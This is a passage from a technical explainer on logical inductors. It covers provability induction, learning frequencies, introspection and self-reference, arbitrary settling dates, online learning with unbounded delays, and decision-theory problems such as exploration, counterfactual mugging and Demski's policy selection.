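The program only has to write the theorems down, so their proofs can be arbitrarily long. Let φ_n be the statement that the slow program prints 0 or 1 for input n. Running the program gives a proof of each φ_n in Peano arithmetic, even if Peano arithmetic cannot prove a single statement covering all inputs. Suppose the proof of φ_n arrives on day 2^n, which for n = 50 is more than 10^15 days after day 50. For large enough n, the inductor will still give φ_n a probability close to 1 by day n, because every earlier case it could check was true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

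To see why the theorem holds, suppose the price of φ_n on day n were below 95 cents for infinitely many n. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, make at least five cents, and repeat. It would never have more than $1 at risk, and its gains would grow without limit.

This trader may be extremely slow. If the proof of φ_n takes until day 2^n and the trader buys its first share on day 1, it gets paid on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and next on day 2^65,536. The first four trades may earn only 20 cents in total. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader could exploit the prices faster, but the theorem doesn't limit how long the inductor can take to recognise a pattern.

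Matching the nth sentence to the nth day is partly a convention. If a program can efficiently list φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, it can also list only the even-numbered sentences, or only those numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. So for large enough n, the inductor is confident of both φ_(2n) and φ_(n²) by day n. The same holds for any other polynomial schedule.

A related theorem covers patterns other than certainty. For any efficiently listed sequence of sentences,

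lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf (highest price of φ_n on day n or later),

where the lim inf of a sequence is the highest level that it eventually stays above, apart from arbitrarily small shortfalls. If each late sentence is going to reach a price of at least 90 cents at some point, then its price is already close to 90 cents or higher on day n. Similarly, if final prices follow a pattern that a program can efficiently calculate, the prices of later sentences stay close to that pattern from day n onward.

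Inductors also learn relations between sentences whose truth they cannot predict. If exactly one of two efficiently listed statements is true for each n, their prices on day n add up to nearly $1 once n is large. The market in A and B was moving toward this over its first three days.

### Trust in stronger axioms

In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic cannot prove that a predictor using the axioms of set theory, ZFC, is trustworthy. A logical inductor can acquire a limited form of this trust by induction. Let f be any computable function and T any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. Then

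P_n("T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer") → 1.

This holds even if the inductor's own deductive process uses only Peano arithmetic and T is ZFC, as long as ZFC is consistent. For Peano arithmetic itself, Friedman and Pudlak proved a lower bound on the length of such proofs. With f(n) = 2^n, the bound means that the proofs arrive exponentially late in the standard deductive process, while the price is near $1 by day n.

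A reasoner that assumes every theory is consistent until it sees a contradiction would also pass this test, but logical inductors pass a harder one. Given an efficient list of inconsistent theories, they learn to distrust the nth theory by day n, even if its shortest contradiction is extremely long. They do not become certain that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of any length, because its axioms do not settle that question. The price of that statement ends up strictly between $0 and $1.

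Early prices also cover assumptions that later turn out to be false. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Fermat's last theorem. In 1993 mathematicians could explain what would follow if it were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. Once there was a proof, its negation implied everything, including 1 = 2. An inductor can express the earlier kind of judgement by dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of φ while φ is still open. (The definition caps the result at 1. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and φ only 1 cent because the inductor has not yet learned how they are related, the plain ratio would be 1,200%.)

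This resembles Garrabrant's 2015 conjecture that one can trust what one learns about an action before learning that the action will not happen. Garrabrant and colleagues expect such conditional beliefs to be reasonable if the condition takes a long time to disprove, but they have not proved this. The lack of a proof also matters for agents built on logical inductors, because they must judge actions they will not take.

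### About 10% for a late digit

Provability induction does not apply if some sentences in a sequence are true, others are false, and no efficient program can tell which. In this case an inductor learns the frequency. Suppose that a share p of the sentences φ_n is true, and that the share is still p in every infinite selection that an efficient program could make, even with the help of the market prices. Then

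P_n(φ_n) → p.

Let φ_n be the statement that a certain digit of π, whose position depends on n, is a 7. A program can compute the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so an inductor learns that digit's value by day n. For the digit in φ_n to remain uncertain on day n, its position has to grow much faster than n. Garrabrant and colleagues set the position with the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any fixed number of repeated exponentials. If no efficient method can predict these digits, the price of φ_n on day n approaches 10 cents.

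If the price were 6 cents instead, a trader could buy 1,000 of these shares over time for $60. About 100 of them would pay $1 each, for a gain of $40. As with proofs, the trader has to wait for the digits before it can safely buy more. The price of each statement eventually moves from about 10 cents to $0 or $1, once the deductive process has settled the digit. Long before then, 10 cents can be the best possible price for that date.

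Such beliefs can look badly calibrated for a long time. For example, one late digit might decide the truth of the first sentence, another the next 10, another the next 100, and another the next 1,000. The last group makes up 90% of the first 1,111 sentences. If each sentence states that its digit is even, 50% is a sensible probability for each, yet most of them may turn out to be true together.

To handle this case, Garrabrant and colleagues use a deferral function f to describe how long feedback takes. Its value f(n) is greater than n, and a program can calculate it in time polynomial in f(n). They require the frequency p only in selections that put a limited total weight on the sentences between day n and day f(n), so that most of the answers can arrive before the selection continues. The prices in the example still approach 50 cents if the digits are unpredictable in this weaker sense.

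### Beliefs about present and future prices

The inductor's prices are themselves results of a computation, so there are sentences about them in the language of arithmetic. On day n, one of the sentences for sale might be that the price of φ_n on day n lies between 70 and 75 cents. For efficiently listed sentences, the inductor learns to answer such questions correctly on the same day. More precisely, for limits a and b and a margin δ_n that shrinks toward 0,

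- if P_n(φ_n) lies between a + δ_n and b − δ_n, then P_n("a < P_n(φ_n) < b") is close to 1;
- if P_n(φ_n) lies below a − δ_n or above b + δ_n, then P_n("a < P_n(φ_n) < b") is close to 0.

This property is called introspection. If the price is 72 cents, the inductor is nearly certain that the price is between 70 and 75 cents. The theorem gives no guarantee when the price is within the margin of either end of the range.

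To state what an inductor expects of its later prices, we need an average. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, its estimate on day n is

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + ... + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")].

If the four prices on day 4 are $1, 80 cents, 50 cents and 10 cents, for example, the estimate is 0.6.

Now let f be a deferral function. For any efficiently listed sentences,

P_n(φ_n) − E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)") → 0.

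The price on day n is therefore close to the inductor's forecast of the price on day f(n). With f(n) = 2^n, the theorem compares the price of the 20th sentence on day 20 with the inductor's forecast of its price on day 1,048,576. If the two kept differing, a trader could buy whichever was cheaper, sell the other, and close both positions on the later day.

The inductor can still expect its beliefs to change. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to a particular digit of π being a 7. It may expect to be almost certain either way by day f(n), with a 10% chance of a price near $1 and a 90% chance of a price near $0. The average is 10 cents, the same as today's price.

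A further theorem concerns how far the inductor trusts a later belief once it supposes what that belief will be. Roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

For example, suppose the inductor assigns a 20% probability to later pricing φ above 95 cents. It must then assign a probability of at least about 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% to φ being true and later having a price that high. It can give φ a low probability today and still give it a high probability conditional on more reasoning making the inductor confident in φ.

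The exact theorem replaces the condition "P_later(φ) > p" with a gradual switch, which is 0 up to the price p, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 slightly above p. Call its value on day f(n) s_n. It depends on P_f(n)(φ_n), and the theorem states that, with an error that disappears as n grows,

E_n(truth value of φ_n × s_n) ≥ p × E_n(s_n).

A sharp condition would make the theorem false for some sentences. Let φ_n be the sentence "the price of φ_n on day f(n) is below one half". If the later price is one half or more, φ_n is false, so today's inductor should give φ_n a probability near 0 conditional on such a price, however high it is. With the gradual switch, the inductor can trust its later beliefs in general and still treat them as wrong in such a case.

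### "My price is below one half"

Sentences can also refer to their own price on the same day. One can use a method that Gödel introduced to write a sentence χ_n that is true exactly when P_n(χ_n) is below one half. No price seems right for χ_n. If the price is below 50 cents, χ_n is true and each share pays $1, so traders should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ_n is false, so traders should sell.

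There is no solution for a trader that switches abruptly. Suppose it buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one share at any other price. The algorithm's adjustment rule then moves every price below 50 cents up to $1 and every other price down to 0, so it leaves no price unchanged.

A continuous strategy must pass through zero between buying and selling. Suppose a trader orders 100 × (0.5 − x) shares at a price of x dollars, where a negative number means selling. At 45 cents it buys five shares, at 55 cents it sells five, and at 50 cents it does nothing, so 50 cents is a fixed point. In effect, continuity prevents a trader from reacting to arbitrarily small differences in price.

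Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the same happens in any logical inductor and for any threshold. If p is a fraction between 0 and 1, and χ_n is true exactly when P_n(χ_n) is below p, then

P_n(χ_n) → p.

With a threshold of 80 cents, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will fall on. As n grows, the share of these sentences that are true returns again and again to about 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think the claim "You will give this claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow" is. If you become confident that you will, you raise your probability, which makes the claim less likely, so you end up very close to 80%.

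After day n the sentence is no longer puzzling, because its truth depends on a computation that has finished. Its price moves to $0 or $1 once the deductive process has listed the result. Someone with a much faster computer could run the inductor's algorithm ahead of time and know the answer before day n, just as a predictor might know an agent's choice before the agent does.

This works only because the algorithm fixes all of a day's prices together. If it priced sentences one after another, a sentence about a later price would have nothing definite to refer to. *Market Logic I* describes a similar market in which a market-maker sets all the day's prices and the traders then decide how much to buy or sell. The market-maker still has to take the traders' reactions into account when choosing prices, and the post keeps prices within a fixed range so that suitable ones exist.

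Within a day, then, prices and trades depend on each other, and no sentence comes before another. The days are ordered, because the algorithm computes each day's prices from those of earlier days and never from later ones, so a price on day 5 can influence a price on day 6. It can also determine a logical fact, because whether χ_5 is true depends on its price on day 5. But the day-5 price of a statement about a digit of π has no influence on that digit.

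## How much of a logical inductor's timetable is arbitrary

For every theorem φ and every logical inductor, there is a settling date from which the price of φ stays close to $1. For any single theorem, one can modify the inductor to make this date as early or as late as one likes, and the result is still a logical inductor. The settling date is therefore not a property of φ alone, as the length of its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is.

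### Changing prices on finitely many days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. One can set every price on day 23 to zero, for example, without violating the criterion.

To see why, suppose a trader exploits the original prices. We can write a second trader that stores the original prices of the first 23 days and uses them in its calculations in place of the altered ones. From day 24 on, it places the orders the first trader would have placed in the original market. The two portfolios can differ only in what the traders bought and sold during the first 23 days, so their values never differ by more than a fixed amount. The first trader's gains are unlimited and its losses limited, so the same is true of the second. The same argument converts a trader that exploits the altered prices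 into one that exploits the original prices.

Let φ be the statement that the quadrillionth decimal digit of π is even. Suppose that φ is true and that some inductor settles on it on day 5,000. If we set the price of φ to $1 for the first 4,999 days, the settling date becomes day 1. If we instead set it to $0 for the first million days, the settling date becomes day 1,000,001 or later. Both altered sequences are logical inductors. In the same way, we can make any finite list of theorems settle in any order.

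We can also change all the prices at once, for example by replacing the prices of the first billion days with those of day one billion. On day 1 the new inductor has the beliefs that the old one took a billion days to reach, and it never loses them.

An inductor's prices can be arbitrary on only finitely many days. If it kept pricing a theorem at 50 cents on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a trader could profit from the error forever. Provability induction, the result that the price on day n of the nth theorem in an efficiently listed sequence approaches $1 as n grows, therefore still holds after any finite change to the prices. The criterion sets no deadline for any single fact. It does set deadlines for the facts in an infinite sequence, but allows any finite number of exceptions.

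A sentence's position in a sequence doesn't determine when a logical inductor learns it either. The statement about the quadrillionth decimal may be third in one efficient list of theorems and millionth in another, and it may be one of the exceptions in both.

An inductor can thus give a price of $1 to a sentence it has no proof of. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an inductor might for a while give a price of $1 to the claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four. It will eventually correct this error, because a sentence's final price can be $1 only if the sentence is a theorem.

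One reason not to tighten the definition so that early days count is that Garrabrant and colleagues use this freedom in a proof. They prove that one can add an axiom ψ to an inductor by conditioning its prices on ψ. This involves dividing by the price of ψ, which fails on days when that price is zero or close to it. If ψ is consistent with the other axioms, there are only finitely many such days, so the proof resets the price of ψ on those days.

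### Theorems, traders and budgets

The 2016 algorithm produces a definite price for every sentence on every day, but those prices depend on the deductive process, the list of traders and the list of fractions that one chooses before running it.

The deductive process matters partly because it determines how much a trader can afford. Suppose a copy of a trader has a budget of $1. It buys one share of φ at 60 cents, and the next day it wants one share of another sentence, ψ, also at 60 cents. If the deductive process has listed φ in the meantime, the first share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the copy has $1.40 and can buy the whole share. If φ is still open, the copy may have only 40 cents left, so the algorithm cuts the order to two thirds of a share. The date on which φ enters the list therefore affects how strongly this trader can push up the price of ψ, even if the two sentences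 are unrelated.

The algorithm has no other information about what sentences mean. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if one numbers the basic sentences, the algorithm receives only messages such as "number 8,517 is false" from the deductive process. Two processes that list the theorems of Peano arithmetic in different orders give the algorithm different evidence on every day, even if they eventually list the same theorems.

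The order of the traders can matter even more. Suppose the only trader with a quick rule for predicting what some slow program prints is tenth in the list, so it starts trading on day 10. Any computable list that includes every efficient trader will do, so this trader could equally be in position 1,000. It would then start on day 1,000, and each of its copies would have only 2^(−990) times its former weight. For a copy with a budget of $5, the algorithm's guaranteed limit on its winnings would rise from $98,304 to about $10^303. The inductor would still have to learn the rule eventually, but it might make far more mistakes first.

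The algorithm also gives a price of zero to every sentence that no active trader's strategy mentions that day, so a theorem can have a price of zero only because the traders that bet on it come late in the list. When several sets of prices would keep the traders' gains small enough, the algorithm uses the first one it finds, so the choice depends on the order in which it tries fractions.

These choices resemble the choice of a universal machine in the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. Changing that machine alters every complexity value by less than a fixed constant, but no constant limits how far apart two inductors' settling dates for a theorem can be, since one can always alter the prices on more days. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some trade-off between an inductor's running time and how quickly its prices converge, and leave it as an open problem.

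### Using the final prices from the start

Although an inductor can have the beliefs of day one billion on day 1, it cannot start with its final prices and never change them. A researcher who posts as Diffractor showed that this would violate the logical induction criterion.

Suppose the language contains statements b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, about which the axioms imply nothing. There are 2^m ways to assign true or false to the first m statements, and exactly one is correct. Because the final prices obey the laws of probability, the prices of these 2^m combinations add up to $1, so the cheapest costs at most 2^(−m) dollars.

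Diffractor's trader works through a list of all such combinations, for every m. Each day it sells what it holds and spends $1 on the next combination. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it can never lose more than $1. For m = 10, some combination costs at most 1/1,024 of a dollar. When the trader reaches that combination, it buys at least 1,024 shares, which puts it ahead by at least $1,023 in the plausible world where the combination is correct. For m = 20, it is ahead by more than a million dollars in some plausible world. Its possible gains grow without limit as m increases, so it exploits the fixed prices.

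In a real inductor, prices move, so the trader may have to sell its shares for less than it paid the day before, and these losses can add up. An inductor can therefore use the same prices for the first billion days, but not forever, even if they are its final prices. The criterion also constrains how prices approach their final values, so being close to those values is not enough to satisfy it.

It is debatable whether the criterion should reject fixed prices. In any given world, the trader is down $1 most of the time and only occasionally appears rich. No program can print the sequence of truth values in a world where the trader's gains are unlimited. If one could, Garrabrant and colleagues' results would keep the final prices of all the sequence's beginnings above some fixed positive amount, which would limit how many shares the trader could buy for $1.

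Diffractor considered two ways to relax the definition of exploitation. One is to ignore unlimited gains that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero. The other is to require that the trader's wealth grow to infinity, instead of only jumping up now and then. A reader sketched an argument that the second change would still rule out fixed prices. A trader could look for sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on such that a share in the conjunction of the first n costs at most 2^(−n) dollars, and spend 2^(−n) dollars on each conjunction. It would spend at most $1 in total and get at least one share each time. If all the sentences were true, its wealth would grow without bound and never fall back.

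Abram Demski called Diffractor's result puzzling but far from damning, and described unpublished work on a weaker criterion that allows fixed prices. The original criterion is defined relative to one particular deductive process, so prices tailored to that process can satisfy it. Demski considers it more important that a method be universal, meaning that it satisfies the criterion for whatever deductive process it receives, as the 2016 algorithm does. According to Demski, who credits most of the proof to Sam Eisenstat, any method that satisfies the weaker criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the original one for every process. If so, the only methods the weaker criterion would add are those that replace learning with foreknowledge of a particular process. Demski stated the theorem from memory, thought it might need further technical assumptions, and had not written it up when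 someone asked about it later.

However, universality does not determine when a method's prices reflect a particular fact. We can modify a universal method to price φ at $1 for the first million days, whatever the deductive process lists, and then continue as usual. For each process, this changes the prices on only finitely many days, so the modified method is still universal.

### Answers that arrive later and later

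Another timing problem affects the results about infinite sequences. A reasoner can learn from its mistakes only once it finds out what they were, and the answers to harder and harder questions can take longer and longer to arrive. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) examines this problem using coins in place of computations. A forecaster predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third 100 times, and so on, and sees how each coin fell only after making all the predictions about it.

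The coins are fair, so the best forecast is always 50%. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor compare this forecast with two "gamblers", one always certain of heads and the other of tails, and score each forecast by its squared error. A forecast of 50% therefore loses 0.25 points every time, while a gambler loses nothing when right and 1 point when wrong. The table shows the total losses for one possible series of results.

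| Coin | Result | Predictions so far | Always 50% | Always heads | Always tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | tails | 11 | 2.75 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | heads | 111 | 27.75 | 11 | 100 |
| 4 | heads | 1,111 | 277.75 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 5 | tails | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 10,011 | 1,100 |

After every coin, one of the gamblers has a lower total loss than the best possible forecaster. The latest coin accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions, so a gambler who gets it right makes up for all earlier losses. A learner that follows whoever has the best record will keep switching between the gamblers.

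Learning theorists usually want a forecaster's average regret to go to zero, where regret is its total loss minus that of the best competitor. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show that no forecaster can achieve this against both gamblers, because it would have to favor the correct side of nearly every coin before seeing it. Whenever it doesn't, one of the gamblers finishes the round ahead by at least 15% of the largest possible total loss.

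Giving later predictions less weight, so that each coin counts about equally, works only if one knows how fast the delays grow. It fails if the kth coin comes up for prediction 10^(10^k) times. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) shows that a single learner can handle unbounded delays by adjusting its learning rate if it knows how late each answer is. But the paper's estimate of the possible error includes a term for the answers still outstanding. In the coin example, nine tenths of all predictions can still be awaiting answers, and no learning rate can bring the average regret to zero.

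### Scoring only after the last answer

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's algorithm, EvOp, scores only a few of the predictions. To compare two forecasters, it waits until they clearly disagree and records both predictions. It then ignores their later predictions until the answer arrives, before looking for another disagreement. In the coin example, this gives one test per coin. After the five coins in the table, the steady forecaster has lost 1.25 points, the heads gambler 3 and the tails gambler 2. On average, a gambler falls another quarter of a point behind the steady forecaster with each coin.

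EvOp compares each forecaster in its list with rivals, adds a penalty for forecasters late in the list, and copies the one whose worst comparison is best. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that EvOp's losses on a subsequence of the questions approach those of a forecaster in the list if that forecaster makes the best possible predictions on the subsequence and the answers eventually arrive. They prove nothing for lists in which the best forecaster's predictions are good but not the best possible.

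Convergence can be extremely slow. A hundred tests would give the steady forecaster an average lead of 25 points over a gambler, but the hundredth coin alone requires 10^99 predictions. The general time limit comes from repeatedly applying a function that describes how the delays grow. Each halving of the acceptable risk of failure adds a fixed number of applications. If the answer to question n arrives at time 2^n, each application turns a time n into at least 2^n. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor write that calling these limits "weak" is an understatement.

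Their proof assumes random outcomes, while the digits of π are fixed. They expected the method to carry over to sequences that look random to every efficient forecaster, but did not know of a satisfactory definition of such sequences. *Logical Induction* supplied one later that year for its theorem about learning frequencies, such as the 10% frequency of a given digit far into π. The theorem's deferral functions, like EvOp's waiting periods, keep thousands of linked sentences from counting as separate evidence.

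The same distinction determines when an inductor's prices are unbiased, meaning that the average difference between prices and truth values goes to zero. For an arbitrary efficient selection of provable and refutable sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the average difference keeps returning close to zero. In between, it can be large. For instance, if a single late digit makes the last 1,000 of 1,111 sentences true, prices of 50 cents are too low by at least 40 cents on average across all 1,111.

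The average difference does converge to zero if the selection leaves enough time for feedback. The selection may include only sentences numbered f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, where f is an increasing deferral function, and the time needed to compute the answer to sentence f(n) must be at most proportional to f(n+1). This condition does not depend on when the deductive process lists the answer. If sentence number m takes 2^m steps to settle, one such selection consists of sentences 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. A faster way to compute the answers would allow a denser selection, so there may be no densest selection for problems like Blum's, which have no fastest program.

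## Choosing with early beliefs, 2017 to 2023

A logical inductor produces probabilities but makes no choices. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm does not decide which questions to think about. The simplest way to build an agent from an inductor is to use the day's prices to estimate the utility of each action, given that the agent takes it, and take the action with the highest estimate. In April 2017 Scott Garrabrant described two problems with this approach. The agent may never discover that it is wrong about an action it rejects, and by the time it acts it may know a fact that it would have done better to ignore.

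### Bets on actions that never happen

Soares and Fallenstein had already identified a problem with judging an action by conditioning on it. If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, the condition has probability zero, so conditioning gives no estimate. An inductor is usually a little unsure what the agent will do, so it can still produce an estimate, but the estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

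Garrabrant's example is a 5-and-10 problem that recurs every day, with a utility of 0.5 for taking the $5 and 1 for taking the $10. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets each day that the utility will be about 0.5 if the agent takes the $5 and about 0 if it takes the $10. No other trader can afford to move the market's estimates far from these values, so the agent takes the $5.

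The first bet is correct. The second is a conditional bet, which is void if the condition is false. A trader can build one by buying a share of "the agent takes the 10 and gets 0" and selling just enough shares of "the agent takes the 10" to cover the cost. When the agent takes the 5, all these shares are worthless, so nobody gains or loses. The rich trader keeps its money and can make the same bets the next day. Traders who correctly bet against it earn nothing either, because their conditional bets are also void. The prices still satisfy the logical induction criterion, and the agent takes the 5 forever.

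An inductor that is certain of everything already proved and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" would avoid this particular mistake, because it would know that the 10 yields 1. But an inductor is meant for problems in which the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to.

### Exploration and its limits

The usual remedy is exploration, or sometimes taking an action that looks bad. Garrabrant's exploring agent takes any action whose price falls below some small ε, say one cent, and otherwise follows its estimates. As long as the agent otherwise prefers the 5, the sentence "the agent takes the 10" is true exactly when its price is below one cent. As with other sentences about their own price, the price settles near the threshold, and the agent takes the 10 on about 1% of days. The rich trader loses its bets on those days, and eventually the agent takes the 10 on all but about 1%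 of days.

A reader suggested giving money to traders who would keep every action's probability above ε. This isn't enough, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent occasionally takes the 10.

Exploration has an obvious cost when an action is disastrous. Garrabrant was more concerned that it creates two ways of taking the same action, one of which nobody with the agent's own beliefs can predict. Suppose that the utility is instead

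(A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000,

where A is 5 or 10 and P(A = 5) is the market's own probability, on the same day, that the agent takes the 5. This resembles Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows only as much as the agent.

| Market's probability of the 5 | Utility of taking the 5 | Utility of taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| near 100% | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| near 0% | 0.005 | 0.010 |

An agent that predictably takes the 5 gets 0.105, while one that predictably takes the 10 gets 0.010. But the market cannot predict which days the agent will explore, so exploring changes A without changing P(A = 5). Whichever option the agent usually takes, it finds by exploring that the 10 pays 0.005 more than the 5. It therefore learns to prefer the 10 and ends up with less than a tenth of what it would get by predictably taking the 5.

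The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to copy the agent. If both have been cooperating, an exploratory defection pays $3 instead of $2, because the opponent didn't predict it. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and both get $1. Abram Demski argues in *Predictable Exploration* that exploring shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, but that in such problems the reward depends on taking it predictably.

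### A bit the agent learns too soon

Garrabrant's second obstacle is a form of counterfactual mugging. For each day n there is a random bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which the axioms do not determine. The agent knows b by day n. The predictor has a far more powerful inductor and can work out what the agent would do for either value of b, including when it would explore, so the first obstacle does not arise. But the predictor learns b only much later. The utility is

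(A + 100 × b × Q) / 1000,

where Q is the predictor's probability that the agent takes the 5 if b is 0. The agent can thus earn a large reward when b is 1, but only through what it would have done had b been 0.

| Policy | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always take the 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| always take the 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| take the 5 if b = 0, the 10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
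| take the 10 if b = 0, the 5 if b = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The third policy is best, but Garrabrant's agent learns the first. When it sees that b is 0, it can't get the large reward, so taking the 10 gives a higher reward. When it sees that b is 1, its present action has no effect on Q, so taking the 10 is again better. Before learning b, the same agent would choose to bind itself to take the 5. It is therefore reflectively unstable, meaning that it wants to replace its own decision rule.

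Garrabrant argues that the situation is less contrived than it looks. Much of poker works the same way. People who have no secret may also refuse to answer a question, even though refusing does them some social harm, so that a refusal gives nothing away when they do have one.

### No prior to go back to

An updateless agent would choose its policy using the beliefs it had before seeing b. An ordinary Bayesian can recover those beliefs because its current beliefs are its prior conditioned on a list of observations, and it can remove b from the list. A logical inductor has no such list, because its traders do their own computations and the results are reflected in its prices.

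Garrabrant had hoped to get around this with universal inductors. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that is given no theorems and assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits. If each bit stands for the truth value of a sentence, conditioning on the theorems of Peano arithmetic or set theory gives a logical inductor for that theory. The unconditioned probabilities look like a prior from before the reasoner knew any logic.

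Universal inductors do not work as a prior about digits of π. A short program prints these digits, so a universal inductor gives their sequence a relatively high probability. It gives a much lower probability to a sequence that follows π for a very long time and then departs from it, because that sequence needs a more complicated description. After seeing enough early digits, a powerful universal inductor can therefore predict the later ones, even without being given the axioms of arithmetic. Garrabrant concluded that universal inductors represent uncertainty about which theory is true, whereas counterfactual mugging with a digit requires uncertainty about what a computation outputs.

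Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* illustrates the difference with the 10^100th binary digit of π. Suppose we condition a universal inductor on just enough axioms to define the digit. Its probability that the digit is 0 is at best around 50% on day 10 and close to 0% or 100% on day 10^100. The axioms we conditioned on are the same on both days, so removing one would not restore the earlier belief. We also cannot get a sensible answer from the later inductor about what it would have believed if the computation had come out the other way.

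Benson-Tilsen asked instead for a "thin" logical prior. It should contain enough information about the consequences of policies for the agent to choose between them, and the chosen policy should be able to use the results of later computations. But calculating the prior more precisely must not make it rule out worlds in which those computations have other results. A few logical facts may be built in from the start, since no earlier version of the agent was ignorant of them. A merely "small" prior, a crude state of belief that the agent computes once and then uses to decide what to compute next, would be trivially stable. We could learn little from it about what the agent will do, except that its actions looked best at one early moment.

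One reader thought a prior that is "not actively bad" should be possible, even if a correct one is not. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski reported that nobody had found anything like a thin prior. Researchers did not return to the idea of using early beliefs to answer queries about later results until the 2020s.

Diffractor argues in *Doubts about Updatelessness* that the request may make no sense. In this version of the mugging, Omega pays the agent $2 if a distant binary digit of π is 1 and the agent would have paid $1 on being told that it was 0. An advanced universal inductor already knows the digit. If it is 1, a policy of paying is worth about $2, because the agent will never really have to pay. If it is 0, the policy is worth about −$1, so the agent refuses, and it seems to lose nothing by refusing because Omega would not have paid the $2 anyway.

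The natural objection is that the agent could not have recognised the false case, because if the digit had been different, the agent's calculation of it would have been different too. Diffractor replies that an inductor's traders calculate π in endlessly many ways, some of them encrypted, approximate or self-checking. To change the digit in all of these calculations, Omega would have to change the rest of mathematics too. If Omega changes only the calculations it recognises, its forecast depends on how well the traders have disguised theirs. Two agents might both know the digit is 1, yet only one would get the money, merely because Omega found it easier to tamper with the other's beliefs. On this view, there is no impossible world for the agent to care about, and what it really cares about is influencing the predictor's computation.

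### Choosing a policy on one day and acting on another

Demski's proposal of December 2017, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, needs no thin prior. It uses the same inductor on two different days. The agent first runs the inductor up to an early day f(n), and with those prices chooses the policy π that has the highest value of

E_f(n)(utility, given that the agent adopts π).

It then runs the inductor up to day n and does whatever π prescribes for the day-n prices. (Unlike the deferral functions in *Logical Induction*, f here has f(n) smaller than n.) One policy is to take the action that looks best given the day-n prices. Another is to pay Omega, whatever those prices imply about the digit.

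The agent still explores, but it explores policies, and its exploration is unpredictable only to the day-f(n) market. Anyone who can run the inductor for longer can see which policy the agent has adopted. The agent therefore learns what happens when others foresee its policy, which it could not learn from ordinary exploration.

The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but it must grow slowly. If the agent picks the highest of many inaccurate estimates, it will tend to pick an overestimate. If the list grows slowly, traders can profit by betting against all the leading policies at once, which removes the bias. Demski expected some rate of growth to work but did not calculate one. The proposal also assumes traders with exponential running time, so that they can handle sentences about the much later day n.

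In counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, the method succeeds if the inductor has not settled the digit by day f(n). If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent chooses its policy for day 1,048,576 on day 20. Suppose the inductor settles the digit on day 500. On day 20 it still assigns about equal probability to both parities, so a policy of paying has an expected value of about $4,950. On day 1,048,576 the agent knows that the digit is even and pays anyway. In the hidden bit problem, b is likewise unknown on the early day, so the best available policy is to take the 5 if b is 0 and the 10 if b is 1.

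In Agent Simulates Predictor, the original agent has more computing time than the predictor but weaker axioms. Since inductors learn to trust stronger axioms, Demski keeps only the difference in time. The predictor runs its inductor to some day before n, and the agent can work out the forecast by day n. What matters is that the policy choice comes earlier still:

day f(n) < the predictor's day < day n.

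The predictor can then calculate which policy the agent chose and respond to it, so the agent does best by one-boxing. How often it should one-box depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the closed box whenever one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent can take both boxes almost 5% of the time and gain nearly $50 on average. If the amount in the closed box is proportional to the probability of one-boxing, each percentage point of two-boxing costs $10,000 and gains $10, so the agent should always take one box.

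An agent that searches for proofs probably cannot do the same. In a discussion of *Predictable Exploration*, a predictor searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, while the agent uses Peano arithmetic alone. An agent that always stopped searching early would take one box and get the million. But an agent that decides for itself when to stop must stop early enough that the predictor can still prove what it will do, but late enough to have verified that the predictor makes no mistakes. Löb's theorem makes it unlikely that any proof length meets both conditions. An inductor can come to trust the predictor through experience, so it can probably reach that trust while the predictor can still prove what it will do.

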